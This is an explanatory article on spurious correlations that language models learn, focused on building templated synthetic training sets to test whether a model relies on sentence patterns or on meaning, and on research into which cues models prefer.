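# Spurious correlations that language models learn from synthetic templated data

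## What a spurious correlation is, and why researchers build training text from templates

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern in training data that helps a model predict the answers in that data, even though the task should not depend on it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn many such patterns from very large amounts of text. To study how this happens, researchers train models on text they build from templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for names and other words.

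*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that correctly answers "France" when asked "Where is Paris located?" but gives the same answer to "Where is Paris undefined?", which has no answer. Both questions follow the same sequence of parts of speech (adverb, verb, proper noun, verb). Shaib and colleagues call a recurring sequence like this a syntactic template. They suggest that the model has learned to associate this template with the subject of countries, and that the association can override what the words mean. Such a model may make mistakes when the same template appears with a different subject.

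The paper also shows a model answering "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", and Zewe, who reported on the work for MIT News, wrote that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense. But in the paper's main experiment, models gave the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time when the familiar pattern was filled with random words, compared with about 90% when a word was replaced by one of opposite meaning. The example with "undefined" is therefore the safer illustration. Even there, the model may just have memorised that Paris goes with France, and only a comparison across subjects can distinguish that from reliance on the pattern.

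### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that follows in the text and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to make that token a little more probable. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 0.11 if it was 0.9.

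Developers first train a language model on trillions of tokens of general text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers. Post-training covers everything that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It normally includes fine-tuning on instructions and further training on judgments about which answers are better. A model can learn a spurious correlation at any of these stages, because each has its own data.

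The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the right token, not on how the model arrived at it. Suppose every training sentence about countries follows one pattern and no other sentence does. A model can then tell that a sentence is about countries from either its words or its pattern, and the loss falls just as far either way. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) argued that when a shallow rule usually gives the correct output, training provides little incentive to learn anything better. An ordinary test will not expose the problem either, because test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so the shallow rule works on them too.

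### What counts as spurious

Statisticians call a correlation between two things spurious when neither causes the other and the correlation comes from chance or a third factor. Machine learning researchers seldom use this definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found a causal definition in 12 of them. Far more often, researchers objected that a correlation fails on new data (44% of papers), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%), or is one a human would not use (18%). Many papers gave more than one reason. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also distinguishes a spurious correlation, which belongs to the data, from a shortcut, which appears only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. A dataset may therefore contain a spurious correlation that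 a particular model ignores.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, which is that no single word should carry any information about the label (the answer a classifier has to give). With two labels, each should have a probability of one half whichever word the text contains. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. They accept that the word usually goes with praise and that a practical classifier does well to use it. But a reviewer can also write "amazing" sarcastically or after a negation. A test of whether a machine understands how words combine therefore has to remove the clue that the single word gives.

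Gardner and colleagues also show why real datasets break this rule. If someone collects reviews but discards a proportion *r* of the negative ones that contain "amazing", the share of positive reviews among those with that word rises from one half to 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, the share is two thirds. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not change the share and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

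In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replied with a small artificial grammar. Every sentence names a food and then gives an opinion of it, as in "The pizza was delicious". The grammar generates the food and the sentiment jointly, and a number α sets how strongly they are correlated. Eisenstein doesn't give α a value; the last column below uses 0.6 for illustration.

| Food | Sentiment | Probability | If α = 0.6 |
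|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | positive | (1 + α)/4 | 0.40 |
| sushi | negative | (1 + α)/4 | 0.40 |
| pizza | negative | (1 − α)/4 | 0.10 |
| sushi | positive | (1 − α)/4 | 0.10 |

In an example set of reviews, half of all sentences are about pizza, and 40% of all sentences are both about pizza and positive. A classifier that answers "positive" whenever it sees the word "pizza" is therefore right on 80% of the pizza sentences. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" leaves the sentence positive. The correlation between "pizza" and the positive label is spurious in the classical sense, because changing the word does not change the label. It is also fragile, because it may not hold in places where reviewers prefer sushi.

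Conversely, a word can affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose the grammar produces four opinions equally often: "was delicious" and "was not disappointing", which are positive, and "was disappointing" and "was not delicious", which are negative. "Delicious" and "not" each appear in one positive and one negative opinion, so neither word alone predicts the label, and the data satisfies Gardner's rule. But adding or removing "not" always reverses the sentiment.

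Eisenstein concludes that frequency counts cannot show which correlations are spurious. Almost every word in realistic text will correlate with some label, and identifying the correlations that threaten a model's reliability requires knowledge of the subject. For instance, a reader knows that the actors' names should not affect whether a film review is favourable.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a similar distinction. A director's name is irrelevant to the sentiment of a review, so a good model should ignore it. The word "not" is necessary, since replacing it often changes the label, but it is not sufficient, since adding it does not reliably produce a given label. A good model has to use "not" together with the rest of the sentence. So a model that responds to a word has not necessarily learned something wrong.

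Anyone can check Gardner's rule by counting, but using it as a target for building datasets causes problems. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) point out that a dataset can be balanced for single words and still contain pairs of words that predict the label. Balancing the pairs leaves predictive triples, and so on, until a dataset balanced for every combination has nothing left to learn. They add that some of these correlations are worth keeping. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model that had not learned this would interpret text less well.

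### Shortcuts in natural data

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. To create the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task makes no sense without the premise, yet the classifier reached 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. It could do this because the workers' writing habits differed by label. When contradicting a premise, for example, they tended to add a negation or write that somebody was sleeping. Gururangan and colleagues called these traces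 annotation artifacts, and later papers still find them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports 61.6% on SNLI for a small model that reads only the hypothesis, compared with 89.4% with both sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found artifacts in inference data written by language models.

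In 2019 McCoy and colleagues tested for particular rules that a model might have learned. The broadest, lexical overlap, is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs. Half fit one of three such rules, and the other half are misleading because the rule gives the wrong answer. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, then one of the strongest, were nearly always right on the first half. They mostly scored below 10% on the misleading half, where guessing gives 50%. Later models did better, though unevenly. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4,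 with no examples in the prompt, got every misleading lexical-overlap pair right but only 73.5% and 80.0% of the misleading pairs for the two narrower rules. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training still averages 9.5% on misleading overlap pairs.

These studies show that models take shortcuts, but they are less able to show why a model took one shortcut and not another, because the researchers had not written the training data. MultiNLI contains 2,158 examples that support the lexical-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. This imbalance could explain BERT's failure, but 133 of the 261 also have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut ("negation means contradiction") and still keep the first. Natural text contains many such overlapping patterns. McCoy and colleagues thought the training data was largely responsible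 for the failure, but they could not fully separate its effect from that of the models' design.

### What templates add, and what they cost

HANS used templates only for the test. The studies in later sections also use them for the training text, so the researcher decides which sentence pattern goes with which subject, which names appear, and how often two cues coincide. A cue is any property of a text that a model could use to predict the answer. The researcher can then write a test sentence that differs from the training sentences in only one cue. A test question can change the meaning but keep the sentence pattern, by replacing "located" with "undefined", or keep the meaning but change the pattern, as in "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" The researcher can also set the strength of a correlation. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) raises it gradually to see when false answers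 increase.

Templates also make the dispute over definitions less of a problem, because the researcher invents the task and states beforehand which cue should decide the answer. That statement provides the domain knowledge Eisenstein asks for.

This control is never complete, however. Words carry their own associations, so "is located in" suggests geography whatever the pattern around it. Shaib and colleagues therefore worded their training sentences as neutrally as they could, saying only that one thing has some relation to another. Pretraining also limits control, because a pretrained model that a researcher fine-tunes was already trained on many mentions of Paris and France.

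The main drawback of templated text is that it is unrealistic. A templated training set may use exactly one sentence pattern for a subject such as countries, while ordinary writing about countries uses thousands. Experiments with templated text can show that a model is able to learn a correlation and rely on it, but not how often that happens with ordinary text.

Templates can also introduce difficulties unrelated to the cue under study, as Joshi and colleagues found when they examined HANS. They tested RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on pairs with high word overlap where the premise does not imply the hypothesis. It scored 56.2% on the templated pairs from HANS and 93.6% on comparable pairs from MultiNLI. The HANS pairs contain passives and words such as "probably", in constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the poor result. The HANS score alone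 would make the model seem far more dependent on word overlap than the MultiNLI score suggests.

Developers also use templated text outside controlled experiments. They fine-tune models on FlanV2, a collection of existing tasks that its makers fitted into a fixed set of templates. This construction ties each task to particular sentence patterns.

### Three kinds of access

What a developer has published determines how far a researcher can trace a correlation from the training data into a model. The label "open", often contrasted with "closed", covers two quite different situations.

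- OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, has public weights (another name for the parameters) and public training data. A researcher can train it further, and can also look up whether a sentence pattern really did go with a subject in the data.
- Llama 4, from Meta, has public weights only. A researcher can train it further and examine its internal workings, but has to guess what it learned from.
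- GPT-4o, from OpenAI, has neither. A researcher can send it prompts and read the replies.

Shaib and colleagues tested OLMo-2, Llama 4 and GPT-4o on tasks from FlanV2. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 was the only model they could confirm had trained on those tasks. They call their results for Llama 4 and GPT-4o speculative because a drop in accuracy on an unfamiliar pattern doesn't show whether the correlation was in the model's training data.

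## Building a templated training set

To test whether a model relies on sentence patterns, a researcher needs training text that pairs each pattern with one kind of subject matter, and test text that pairs them differently. The six steps are to name two cues, decide how strongly to correlate them, write the templates, fill the slots, hold out the combinations that distinguish the cues, and add a control set in which the cues are independent.

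### The six steps in an invented example

The researcher makes a planted cue coincide with the intended cue, which is the one that should decide the answer. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) shows the general form as a causal diagram in which a label and a shortcut feature both affect the text and may be correlated. Its method requires a list of the values the shortcut can take, which the researcher already has for templated text because the shortcut is the template.

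Suppose a model has to complete sentences about 800 made-up names, split evenly among four domains (countries, occupations, literary genres and languages). Each name has one correct answer, such as Norway for Velmora or carpentry for Tarvin. Each domain has 20 possible answers, so ten names share each answer. The intended cue is the name, which determines the answer, but the template is a planted cue that identifies only the domain and so narrows the 80 possible answers to 20.

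The researcher then decides how closely to tie template and domain. If every domain always uses its own template, the training set is ambiguous, because a model could tell the domain of any sentence from either the name or the template. This design is useful for testing which cue a model prefers. Alternatively, the researcher can set a correlation strength, ρ, as *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* does for surnames. A name then gets its own domain's template with probability ρ. Otherwise, a program picks one of the four templates at random, possibly the same one. This design is useful for testing how strong a correlation must be before it affects the model.

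The four templates for the example could be these:

| Domain | Template | Name and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | NAME is generally linked with ANSWER. | Velmora, Norway |
| Occupations | Most people associate NAME with ANSWER. | Tarvin, carpentry |
| Genres | Alongside NAME there usually appears ANSWER. | Osketh, satire |
| Languages | Whoever mentions NAME also mentions ANSWER. | Brindal, Welsh |

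All four templates have the same number of words and the same punctuation. None mentions places, work, books or speech, and any name fits any of them. The answer comes last because a language model predicts each word from the words before it. When Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) built short biographies of invented people for *How do language models learn facts?*, they checked by hand that the person's name and the words identifying the kind of fact came before the fact itself, so that a model with perfect knowledge could reach a loss of zero.

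A program now fills the slots, and it can generate a lot of text from even short lists. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) combines 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 surnames into 160 million possible people. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) has 50 templates for each of six facts about a person and puts the six sentences in any order, which allows about 11 trillion different biographies of the same person. The example needs only one sentence per name, or 800 in all.

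For the test, the researcher puts each name into the three templates that belong to other domains, which gives 2,400 sentences. One of them begins "Most people associate Velmora with". A model that relies on the name will complete it with "Norway", and one that relies on the template will complete it with an occupation. The names must appear in training because a model can't infer from the word "Velmora" that it goes with Norway. Only the combination of name and template is new. Zucchet and colleagues held out combinations in a similar way. They had 25 templates for each kind of fact and split them differently for each person, with 20 for training and five for testing.

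Without held-out combinations, nothing distinguishes the two cues. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) describes a collection of true and fake news in which no publisher appears with both kinds of article, so a rule that recognises the publisher's style fits the data just as well as one that judges the content. A more powerful pretrained model learned the publishers' style more thoroughly than a simple linear classifier did, and it lost 2.5 times as much average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the articles) when style stopped predicting the label. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) makes the same point about small training sets, which may lack the counterexamples needed to rule out a wrong hypothesis.

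The control set contains the same 800 names and answers but splits each domain's names evenly among the four templates, 50 to each. Every template still occurs 200 times, and only the pairing of domains with templates has changed. The researcher trains a second copy of the model on this set and compares the two copies on the 1,800 test sentences whose combination of name and template neither has seen. Both copies will do badly on a template that is harder to answer, so the researcher attributes only the difference between them to the correlation.

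A control can also test whether a model can use each cue at all. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave models sentence classification tasks in which a grammatical cue and a superficial one always agreed. They added nine control tasks, each depending on a single cue. If a model scored below 0.7 on a control task, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, they discarded its results for every task involving that cue, because failure to use a cue is not evidence of a preference if the model cannot detect it.

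### How predictive a template is

Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive in a domain when it is significantly more frequent there than in the dataset as a whole. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives a predictiveness ratio:

P(template given domain) / P(template)

In the ambiguous version of the example, every sentence about countries uses "is generally linked with", so the first probability is 1. That template accounts for 200 of the 800 sentences, so the second probability is 0.25 and the ratio is 4.

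Bayes' rule gives the same number from the reader's side. It states that

P(domain given template) = P(template given domain) × P(domain) / P(template).

Dividing both sides by P(domain) leaves

P(domain given template) / P(domain) = P(template given domain) / P(template).

The left-hand side is the factor by which the template raises the probability of the domain. Before reading the sentence, a model can give countries a probability of 0.25. After seeing the template, it can raise that probability to 1, and 1 divided by 0.25 is again 4. In the control set, each domain uses all four templates equally, so the template carries no information about the domain. Both probabilities in the original ratio are then 0.25, and the ratio is 1.

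Between these extremes, a domain uses its own template with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/4, and the ratio is 1 + 3ρ.

| ρ | Share of a domain's names with its own template | Names out of 200 with another template (on average) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 150 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 75 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 92.5% | 15 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 4 |

The highest possible ratio depends on the number of domains. With ten equal domains it would be 10, and a ratio of 4 would mean a ρ of only one third. The ratio can also be misleading when counts are small, because a template that occurs only once always has the highest ratio its domain allows. A researcher should look at the count as well as the ratio.

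The logarithm of the ratio is a standard statistic called pointwise mutual information. In the example, it equals the amount by which the template lowers the loss for a model that hasn't learned any names. Such a model has a loss of ln 80, or 4.38, if it guesses evenly among all 80 answers, and ln 20, or 3.00, if it guesses evenly among the 20 answers in the right domain. The difference is ln 4, or 1.39.

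Zucchet and colleagues use the term "no-knowledge baseline" for the loss of a model that knows how common each answer is but nothing about individuals. Their models reached this loss early in training and stayed there for a while before learning about particular people. The delay grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Testing the example at that stage would show complete reliance on the template, simply because the model hadn't yet learned the names. Accuracy on the original combinations would reveal the problem, because it would be only about 5%. The cross-domain test is informative only once that accuracy is high.

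### Choices that affect the result

Real names make the text more like what developers train on, and knowledge bases contain thousands of them. Shaib and colleagues took their names from a knowledge base derived from Wikipedia. But a pretrained model may answer from what it learned about a real name in pretraining, regardless of the template. Invented names avoid most of this problem, though they can still resemble real ones. A surname ending in "kov", for example, suggests Russia. The researcher can check for such associations by testing the model on the test sentences before training it on the templated data. In the example, its accuracy should then be about 1 in 80.

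Using one template per domain makes the correlation as strong and simple as possible, but a failure could then also come from the lack of variation in the text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. When each person had a single biography, the models could recite it, but after fine-tuning on questions about half the people, they could answer almost none about the other half. Accuracy improved a great deal when the training text described each person in several wordings or shuffled the sentences.

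A model that has seen only one sentence about Velmora may also fail on every other sentence about Velmora, which would look like reliance on the template. The control set helps detect this because its names also appear in one sentence each, so the model would show the same weakness there. The researcher can also write several sentences for each name, changing the words but keeping the domain's sequence of parts of speech, such as "Velmora is commonly paired with Norway". This makes individual words less useful as a cue without changing the pattern.

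Writing many such sentences by hand is slow. Shaib and colleagues wrote two for each pattern, had the language model Claude Sonnet produce the rest, and checked and corrected its output by hand. This saves time, but model-written sentences have stylistic quirks of their own, which can differ from one domain to another.

Training from scratch gives the most control over what a model has learned. Allen-Zhu and Li chose it because the web text used for pretraining may contain test questions, and there is no practical way to rule this out. However, models trained from scratch are usually small (most of those in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments had 44 million parameters) and lack any biases that pretraining on ordinary text would have given them.

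Fine-tuning a pretrained model is closer to what developers do, but besides the problem of prior knowledge, it can damage what the model had already learned. Zucchet and colleagues found that training on new people quickly corrupted stored facts about earlier ones, so part of a drop in accuracy may be forgetting. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* uses both approaches, training small models from scratch and continuing the pretraining of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of web text and invented biographies that another model had rewritten to sound more natural. A result that appears in both settings is harder to attribute to the weaknesses of either.

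Researchers can also filter natural text instead of using templates. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered restaurant reviews, keeping only positive ones that mentioned the ambiance and negative ones that didn't. This left 4,038 examples for training and 4,279 counterexamples for testing. The sentences are real, but nobody controlled what else differs between the two groups. Positive reviews that mention the ambiance might be longer, for instance, or come from more expensive restaurants.

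### Design failures and how to check for them

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) points out that the regularities that matter are visible only across the whole dataset. Checks for faults therefore have to be statistical, because reading the individual sentences won't reveal most of them.

Templates often contain an unintended third cue. If the occupation template had twelve words and ended in an exclamation mark, then length, punctuation and sentence pattern would all reveal the domain, and the experiment could not separate them. Topic can also interfere if one template mentions travel or money. To check for such cues, the researcher trains a simple classifier to predict the domain from one property at a time, such as sentence length. In the example, it should be right 25% of the time. The same classifier, given only names it hasn't seen, should also score 25%. A higher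 score would mean that the made-up names for countries sound different from those for languages.

If a classifier succeeds when it sees only part of the input, the data has a problem, but the data may still have one if the classifier fails. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* shows this with "hard" examples from SNLI, which a classifier could not solve from the second sentence (the hypothesis) alone. Adding one word of the first sentence was enough to solve 15% of them. The control set offers some protection against cues that such classifiers miss, as long as it uses the same names and templates.

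Some third cues come from how the text is processed. A program that splits text into tokens may turn "1990." into one token that includes the full stop, so the answer also marks the end of the sentence. Zucchet and colleagues inserted names and answers after this step to keep them separate from the surrounding text. Other cues come from the facts themselves. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the city where a person works depends on the employer, and many employers are in New York, so a model can often guess the city without knowing the person. Zucchet and colleagues removed this link. A researcher who wants to keep such a link can see how much it helps by calculating, for each kind of fact, the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

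Sentences written by a language model can introduce cues on a larger scale. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak gave three language models the instructions that crowd workers had received for SNLI. Classifiers given only the second sentence of each pair reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written one. A simple classifier using only ten words passed 60%, compared with about a third for guessing.

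The words that predicted labels came from stock phrases and from the prompt. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and 92% of its sentences containing "swimming" had the label "contradiction". If the three labels are equally common, that is a predictiveness ratio of about 2.8. "Someone" and "catch", two of the words that predicted the neutral label in Llama-2's sentences, appeared in the prompt's example of a neutral sentence.

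Proebsting and Poliak found these words by listing every word that appeared with a single label at least 80% of the time and sorting the list by frequency. A researcher can find give-away words in a templated set the same way, using domains in place of labels. Many of them can be prevented by asking the model for sentences without telling it the domain, then assigning the sentences to domains at random.

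In some datasets, only the template identifies the relation being tested, so a model that uses the template is behaving correctly. Shaib and colleagues give an example among the answers they counted as cross-domain errors. OLMo-2 had to complete "United Kingdom is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", a sentence from the country domain. The expected answer was "London", and the model gave "England". This is a reasonable reply, because the neutral wording removes everything that would show that the answer should be a capital.

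To check for this, the researcher lists all names that appear in more than one domain. The invented example has none, so the name alone always determines the answer. With real names this check isn't enough, because a pretrained model has learned many relations that the dataset leaves out. In that case, the researcher should also look up each wrong answer in a knowledge base and count separately those that are true of the name under some other relation.

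The last fault is a test sentence so odd that the model's answer is hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues include sentences made of random words, such as "Luminous staplers hover beneath Nintendo violently evaporates inside", with "Japan" as the expected answer. A model that doesn't produce "Japan" may be responding sensibly to nonsense. Sentences meant to reverse the meaning can also fail to do so. One replaces "have a fundamental association with" with "lack a superficial detachment with". Lacking detachment from something is close to being attached to it, so a model that gives the usual answer hasn't necessarily ignored the meaning.

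People who don't know the expected answer can write down what answer, if any, each of these sentences calls for, and the researcher can drop those on which they disagree. Strange content does less harm when it is spread evenly. Warstadt and colleagues' program produced sentences such as "The lawyer was sinking all canoes", but a sentence's plausibility was unrelated to either cue, so it could not favour one over the other.

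## Finding out which of two cues a model prefers

Researchers train a model on an ambiguous set, in which both cues point to the same answer, and then test it on the held-out combinations, in which the cues conflict. They say the model "prefers" the cue that its answers follow on this test.

In the example below, a model has to sort sentences into class 1 and class 0. During training, every sentence in class 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the". The sentences in class 0 have neither property.

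| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats that ate the fish are purring. | yes | yes | training, class 1 |
| Cats that are eating some fish purr. | no | no | training, class 0 |
| Cats that ate some fish are purring. | yes | no | test |
| Cats that are eating the fish purr. | no | yes | test |

All four sentences contain a verb ending in "-ing", so a model can't separate the classes by the ending alone. To use the verb, it has to work out which verb is the main one, but to use "the", it only has to detect a single word. A model that puts the third sentence in class 1 and the fourth in class 0 follows the verb, and a model that does the opposite follows "the". A model that puts both in the same class may just favour one label, so the test needs both of the missing combinations.

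### The Mixed Signals Generalization Set

The example is a simplified version of one of the 20 tasks in the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, which Warstadt and colleagues released in 2020. Each task pairs one of four linguistic cues with one of five surface cues. The linguistic cues are a main verb in "-ing", an irregular past tense, an adjective, and a grammatical construction found in "Sue is eager to sleep" but not in "Sue is likely to sleep". The surface cues are the presence of "the", "the" as the first word, "the" before "a", sentence length, and capital letters at the start of every word, as in a title.

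A model could do well on such a test by recognising a template or a particular verb from training. Warstadt and colleagues therefore wrote the test sentences from separate templates and, in tasks that depend on knowing certain words, used different words as well. They also made a set of sentences from the new templates in which the cues still agreed. If a model fails on those, the unfamiliar templates are the problem, and its other test answers are weak evidence of which cue it prefers.

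Their score is the correlation between the model's answers and the answers the linguistic cue implies. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic cue and −1 if it always follows the surface cue. If the two classes are equally common and the model follows the linguistic cue at the same rate in both, the score is twice that rate minus 1, so 90% gives 0.8 and 10% gives −0.8. A score near 0 is ambiguous because it can come from guessing or from using both cues.

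To find out how this preference depends on pretraining, Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, which learns by predicting words hidden within a text, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimated at about 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned each model on each task, both with the fully ambiguous training set and with versions in which disambiguating examples replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of it. In these examples, the label follows the linguistic cue and contradicts the surface cue. In a training set of 10,000 sentences, they would number 10, 30 or 100.

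| Pretraining text | Preference with no disambiguating examples | Share of such examples at which the linguistic cue began to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | surface | change incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million words | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | surface | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion words | often linguistic, but surface much of the time | change already under way at 0% |

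Most of the models with little pretraining could detect the linguistic cues. They usually scored close to the maximum on control tasks where the linguistic cue was the only one available, although those pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and on the "eager to sleep" construction. Learning to detect a cue therefore took much less text than learning to prefer it, so a researcher cannot infer from a model's grammatical knowledge that the model will use it after fine-tuning.

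The comparison with RoBERTa-base is less controlled than the others because its developers pretrained it separately, and on news and web text as well as the encyclopedia articles and books that Warstadt and colleagues used. The wider range of text may account for part of the difference in results between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

The averages also hide large differences between cues. Most of the models followed the linguistic cue when the alternative was sentence length, even with no disambiguating examples. They strongly preferred title-style capitals to any linguistic cue, and more weakly preferred the presence or position of "the". RoBERTa-base was the only one that usually ignored the presence of "the" when it matched the labels perfectly. Researchers therefore need a way to predict which shortcuts a model will take.

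### Extractability and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that which cue a model uses depends on how easily it can extract each cue from the text and how much evidence the training data contains against the spurious cue. They measured that evidence as the share of examples that have the spurious cue but not the intended one.

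To measure how hard a cue is to extract, they trained a classifier to detect it from gradually increasing amounts of data. At each stage they used the classifier to predict the next block of labels and counted how many bits of information its mistakes cost:

cost of a label = −log₂(probability the classifier gave that label)

Encoding a label takes 1 bit if the classifier gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.014 bits at 0.99. The total over all blocks is the minimum description length, or MDL. An easy cue has a low MDL because the classifier soon makes confident and correct predictions. Relative extractability is the MDL of the spurious cue divided by that of the intended cue, so a higher value means that the intended cue is easier to extract relative to the spurious one.

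Their cleanest test used sequences of ten numbers and a small network trained from scratch. The spurious cue was always the presence of the number 2, which had a minimum description length (MDL) of about 400 bits. The intended cue varied. When it was the presence of the number 1, with an MDL of 290 bits, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the spurious cue. When it was that the first number equals the last, with an MDL of about 398,000 bits, the network kept relying on the number 2 even when a large part of the training data contradicted that cue.

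Lovering and colleagues repeated the test with pretrained models and English sentences. They used templates to build 20 training sets in which the model had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones while a spurious cue coincided with the grammatical label. In one set, grammatical sentences contained a negation, as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned." A counterexample was "The student who was not wrong ever resigned", which has a negation in a place where it does not permit "ever". For each set, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model performed nearly perfectly.

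The more extractable the intended cue was relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the models needed to learn it. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When the intended cue was easier to extract, models often learned it without any counterexamples in the training data. GPT-2 had the weakest correlation. It is the only one of the four trained purely to predict the next token, as the models behind today's chatbots are.

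Two features of the method make the correlation less informative than it seems. First, sentences with only the intended cue were hard to generate, so Lovering and colleagues estimated that cue's extractability by training a classifier to tell sentences with both cues from sentences with only the spurious cue. The fine-tuned model has to learn the same distinction from the counterexamples, so the two measurements overlap. Second, they let this training change all of the model's parameters, so their MDL measures how quickly the whole model can learn a cue rather than how clearly the cue already appears in its activations.

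Extractability helps explain why a sentence pattern can compete so strongly with another cue in templated data, such as the invented set of 800 names. A model sees each template many times but has to learn the answer for each name separately.

### Predictivity and availability

Lovering and colleagues note that they did not establish that extractability causes a model to use a cue. Showing that requires changing how easy a cue is to extract while keeping everything else the same. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) did this with artificial data in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish predictivity, which is how often a cue indicates the right label, from availability, which is how easily a network can extract it.

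Hermann and colleagues make each example, a list of 100 numbers, by adding two patterns. One pattern carries the core cue, which predicts the label better, and the other carries the shortcut. Multiplying a pattern by a larger constant makes its cue more available without changing how well the cue predicts the label. Both cues are informative, so even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. They therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's reliance on it.

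When both cues indicated the right label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core cue. For example, they showed a shortcut bias when the shortcut was right 85% of the time, the core cue was right 90%, and the shortcut's pattern was 64 times as strong. The bias was larger in networks with more layers and small in linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs.

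Hermann and colleagues also derive the direction of the bias mathematically for a simple nonlinear network. Let *a* be the strength of a cue's pattern, and let μ be the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. A larger μ means a more predictive cue. The network is then more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product

*a* × μ.

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. According to this formula, the model prefers the weaker predictor once its pattern is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times as strong as the other's. The formula gives only the direction of the effect, which may be very small near that point, and the proof relies on several approximations.

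Hermann and colleagues also tested the effect of availability with images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape helped predict the label. An image classifier relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. These experiments did not involve language models, but a property that affects every word of a passage, such as its language, may have a similar advantage over one that appears in a single clause.

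### A common scale for 37 cues

A 2026 study set out to rank 37 properties of text on a single scale by testing them against each other in pairs. Each property has two values. The properties include the language of a passage (Spanish or English), whether it contains computer code, its tone, whether it is true, and whether it contains a particular planted word. The author could build 663 of the 666 possible pairs. For the other three, it was not possible to write passages with all four combinations of values.

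In the contest between language and code, one class consisted of Spanish passages with code and the other of English prose. The test passages were Spanish prose and English passages with code. The study ran each contest again with the correlation reversed, so in this example English passages with code formed one class and Spanish prose the other. This gave 1,326 contests in all.

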